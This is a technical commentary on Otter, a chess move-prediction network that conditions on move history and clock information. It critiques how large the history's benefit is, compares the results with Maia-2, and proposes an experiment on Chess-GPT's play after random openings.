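Ratings don't restore everything that a position leaves out. They don't show which piece the opponent just moved, or what plan a player has been following. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, added this kind of information to a network with 15.3 million parameters. Otter receives the board, both ratings, the last 20 moves and information about the clock. A small transformer processes the moves, and each of the 64 square tokens can then draw on individual moves through attention. A summary of the history also joins the ratings and clock information in a vector c, which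 changes the queries Q in every attention layer:

Q* = Q + cW

where W is a learned matrix.

Kumar S tested three versions of a network on 1.1 million positions from human games, divided equally among 11 rating bands. Given the board and ratings, the network predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%.

The gain from the move history was 5.0 to 5.4 percentage points in every rating band. Since the network already had the ratings, the moves probably helped mostly by providing other information, such as the opponent's last move. Recent moves seem to matter most, because limiting the full network to the last five moves lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

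Kumar S concludes that ignoring the history is the main weakness of earlier networks. But Maia-2, which isn't given the history, is reported to predict 53.25% of moves, more than the version of Otter that is given the history but not the clock. The figures come from different test data, but they suggest that Otter's simplest version was weak for reasons other than its missing history.

The results by stage of the game support the same conclusion. In the first ten plies, the full version's accuracy was 12.6 points higher than the simplest version's, the largest gain reported for any stage. But the move history adds little this early, because most of the earlier moves can be inferred from the position, and before the first move there is no history. The clock may account for some of this gain. The overall benefit of the move history is probably smaller than five points. Including 12 earlier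 plies in the original Maia raised its accuracy by about three points.

Otter could also help explain Chess-GPT's weak play after random openings. Researchers could give Otter the board after 20 random moves and either include or hide those moves. Otter receives the board directly, so it couldn't lose track of the pieces. If it played worse with the random moves included, they would be the cause. Researchers would need to run the same comparison after normal openings, because Otter's training included an empty history only at the start of a game. They could then raise the rating input to see whether that restores good play, as the skill vector partly did for Chess-GPT.
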